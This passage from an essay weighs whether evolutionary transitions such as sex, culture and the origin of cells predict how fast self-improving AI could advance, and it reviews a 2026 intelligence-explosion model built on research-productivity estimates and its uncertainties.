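Unlike natural selection, AI researchers, human or artificial, choose their changes on purpose. People usually take this as a reason to expect the transition to self-redesigning AI to go faster than any earlier one. Researchers can aim for an improvement that will only be useful later, and combine two ideas without waiting for both to spread through a population.

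The foresight of human programmers also weakens the analogy. On Yudkowsky's account, sex could have a large effect because natural selection had missed an idea that a good programmer would have had within ten minutes. Thousands of good programmers have now worked on AI for years and have presumably found most ideas that simple, so fewer simple changes with such large effects should remain. A change that depends on research nobody has yet done could still have a large effect, but the history of sex is not evidence of how likely that is.

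A second difference is the delay before a better optimizer brings benefits. In biology, a better optimizer had to survive for thousands of generations before its benefits showed, and they may have taken more than a billion years to appear in the fossil record. A company can use a better training method for its next model. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (by the philosopher Toby Ord) treats the length of each round of improvement as the key to runaway growth. If every round takes the same time, growth can be very fast but can't become infinite at a finite date, however quickly the gains increase. If the rounds shrink towards zero, it can, even when each one adds the same amount. For example, if the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years.

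On Ord's analysis, the length of each round is decisive, so the human transition is more informative than the evolution of sex. Sex did not change the length of a generation, but culture greatly shortened the rounds because people can copy a good idea the day they see it. An AI that shortened the rounds again would resemble the human transition in this respect. The main obstacle is the length of training runs, the largest of which can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, though they acknowledge that nobody knows how far this could go.

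AI research also depends on experiments, which use computing hardware that takes years to build. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this constraint mixed. If the experiments needed to find improvements grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion. More efficient algorithms would not remove the constraint, because they would reduce the computing needed for experiments and for training by the same factor. If researchers can instead learn what works at large scale from small experiments, the constraint is much weaker.

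AI looks much like the older cases in its dependence on hardware. Large animals may have had to wait for oxygen levels to rise, and sparse populations may have held back early culture. In each case, something outside the optimizer could have limited the pace of change long after the optimizer improved. The historical record is better evidence for a similar delay with AI than for an immediate jump.

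### AI as a major transition

Some scientists place AI in the same series of transitions as cells, sex and language. In 2016 Michael Gillings, Martin Hilbert and Darrell Kemp argued in *Trends in Ecology & Evolution* that digital information could bring about a transition comparable to the origins of DNA and language, because it replicates accurately, spreads according to how useful it is, and can be recombined almost without limit. They discussed speed, but they measured the amount of stored information, which was growing exponentially. That is closer to measuring the size of a population than how fast it adapts.

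In 2025 the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* whether people and AI could become a new kind of individual. The two might depend on each other so closely that selection would act on them together, as it came to act on the first complex cells and the bacteria living inside them. This idea fits Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's definition of a major transition, which concerns individuals and inheritance, but it is not a forecast that AI will improve itself quickly.

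If anything, such a transition would be slow. By the replacement formula, a human–AI partnership that gave people 10% more children would take about 450 generations, or 9,000 years, to replace its rivals in a population of eight billion. AI tools spread between unrelated people far faster than that, but this is cultural spread, which doesn't require a new individual to form. AI may be a major transition in the biologists' sense, but we couldn't infer from that whether it will advance in weeks or in decades.

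### A forecast without evolution

The most prominent recent case for an intelligence explosion is a September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, a group of more than 20 that includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The paper relies on AI companies' own figures for how much research AI does, trends in the length of tasks AI can complete, and estimates of the return to research effort. It doesn't use evolutionary history, and it doesn't mention sex, language, farming or the Industrial Revolution as precedents.

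Their model uses a version of the economists' equation for research productivity, with A as the quality of AI software and E as the amount of research labour:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

As before, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and the added exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. Once AI does all the research, better software means proportionately more or better researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if r = λ/β is above one, continues at a constant rate if r equals one, and fades if r is below one.

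The values come from a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. The average values are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these averages, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first takes four and a half months, nine doublings take about 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

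The forecast depends on estimates of r, which are imprecise. For two of the three areas, the 90% range includes values below one, at which the explosion would not happen. Ho and Whitfill also had to use data from years of rapid growth in computing power, so they may have attributed to software some gains that came from hardware. Chan and colleagues say this would make the estimate of r too high. They also list reasons it could be too low, such as leaving out improvements made after a model's initial training. The underlying equation has been tested only on growth of a few percent a year.

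Chan and colleagues accept that AI has not yet made research productive enough to start an intelligence explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* estimates that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. They disagree about quantities that companies could measure and publish, and those measurements would be considerably better evidence than fossils.

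Chan and colleagues do use history, mostly as a source of caution. They cite Bloom and colleagues' finding that research productivity has been falling. Their one precedent for a feedback loop is chip design, where better chips run better design tools. That loop has operated for decades without runaway growth, so they have to argue that AI will differ because it can take over a growing share of the work from people.
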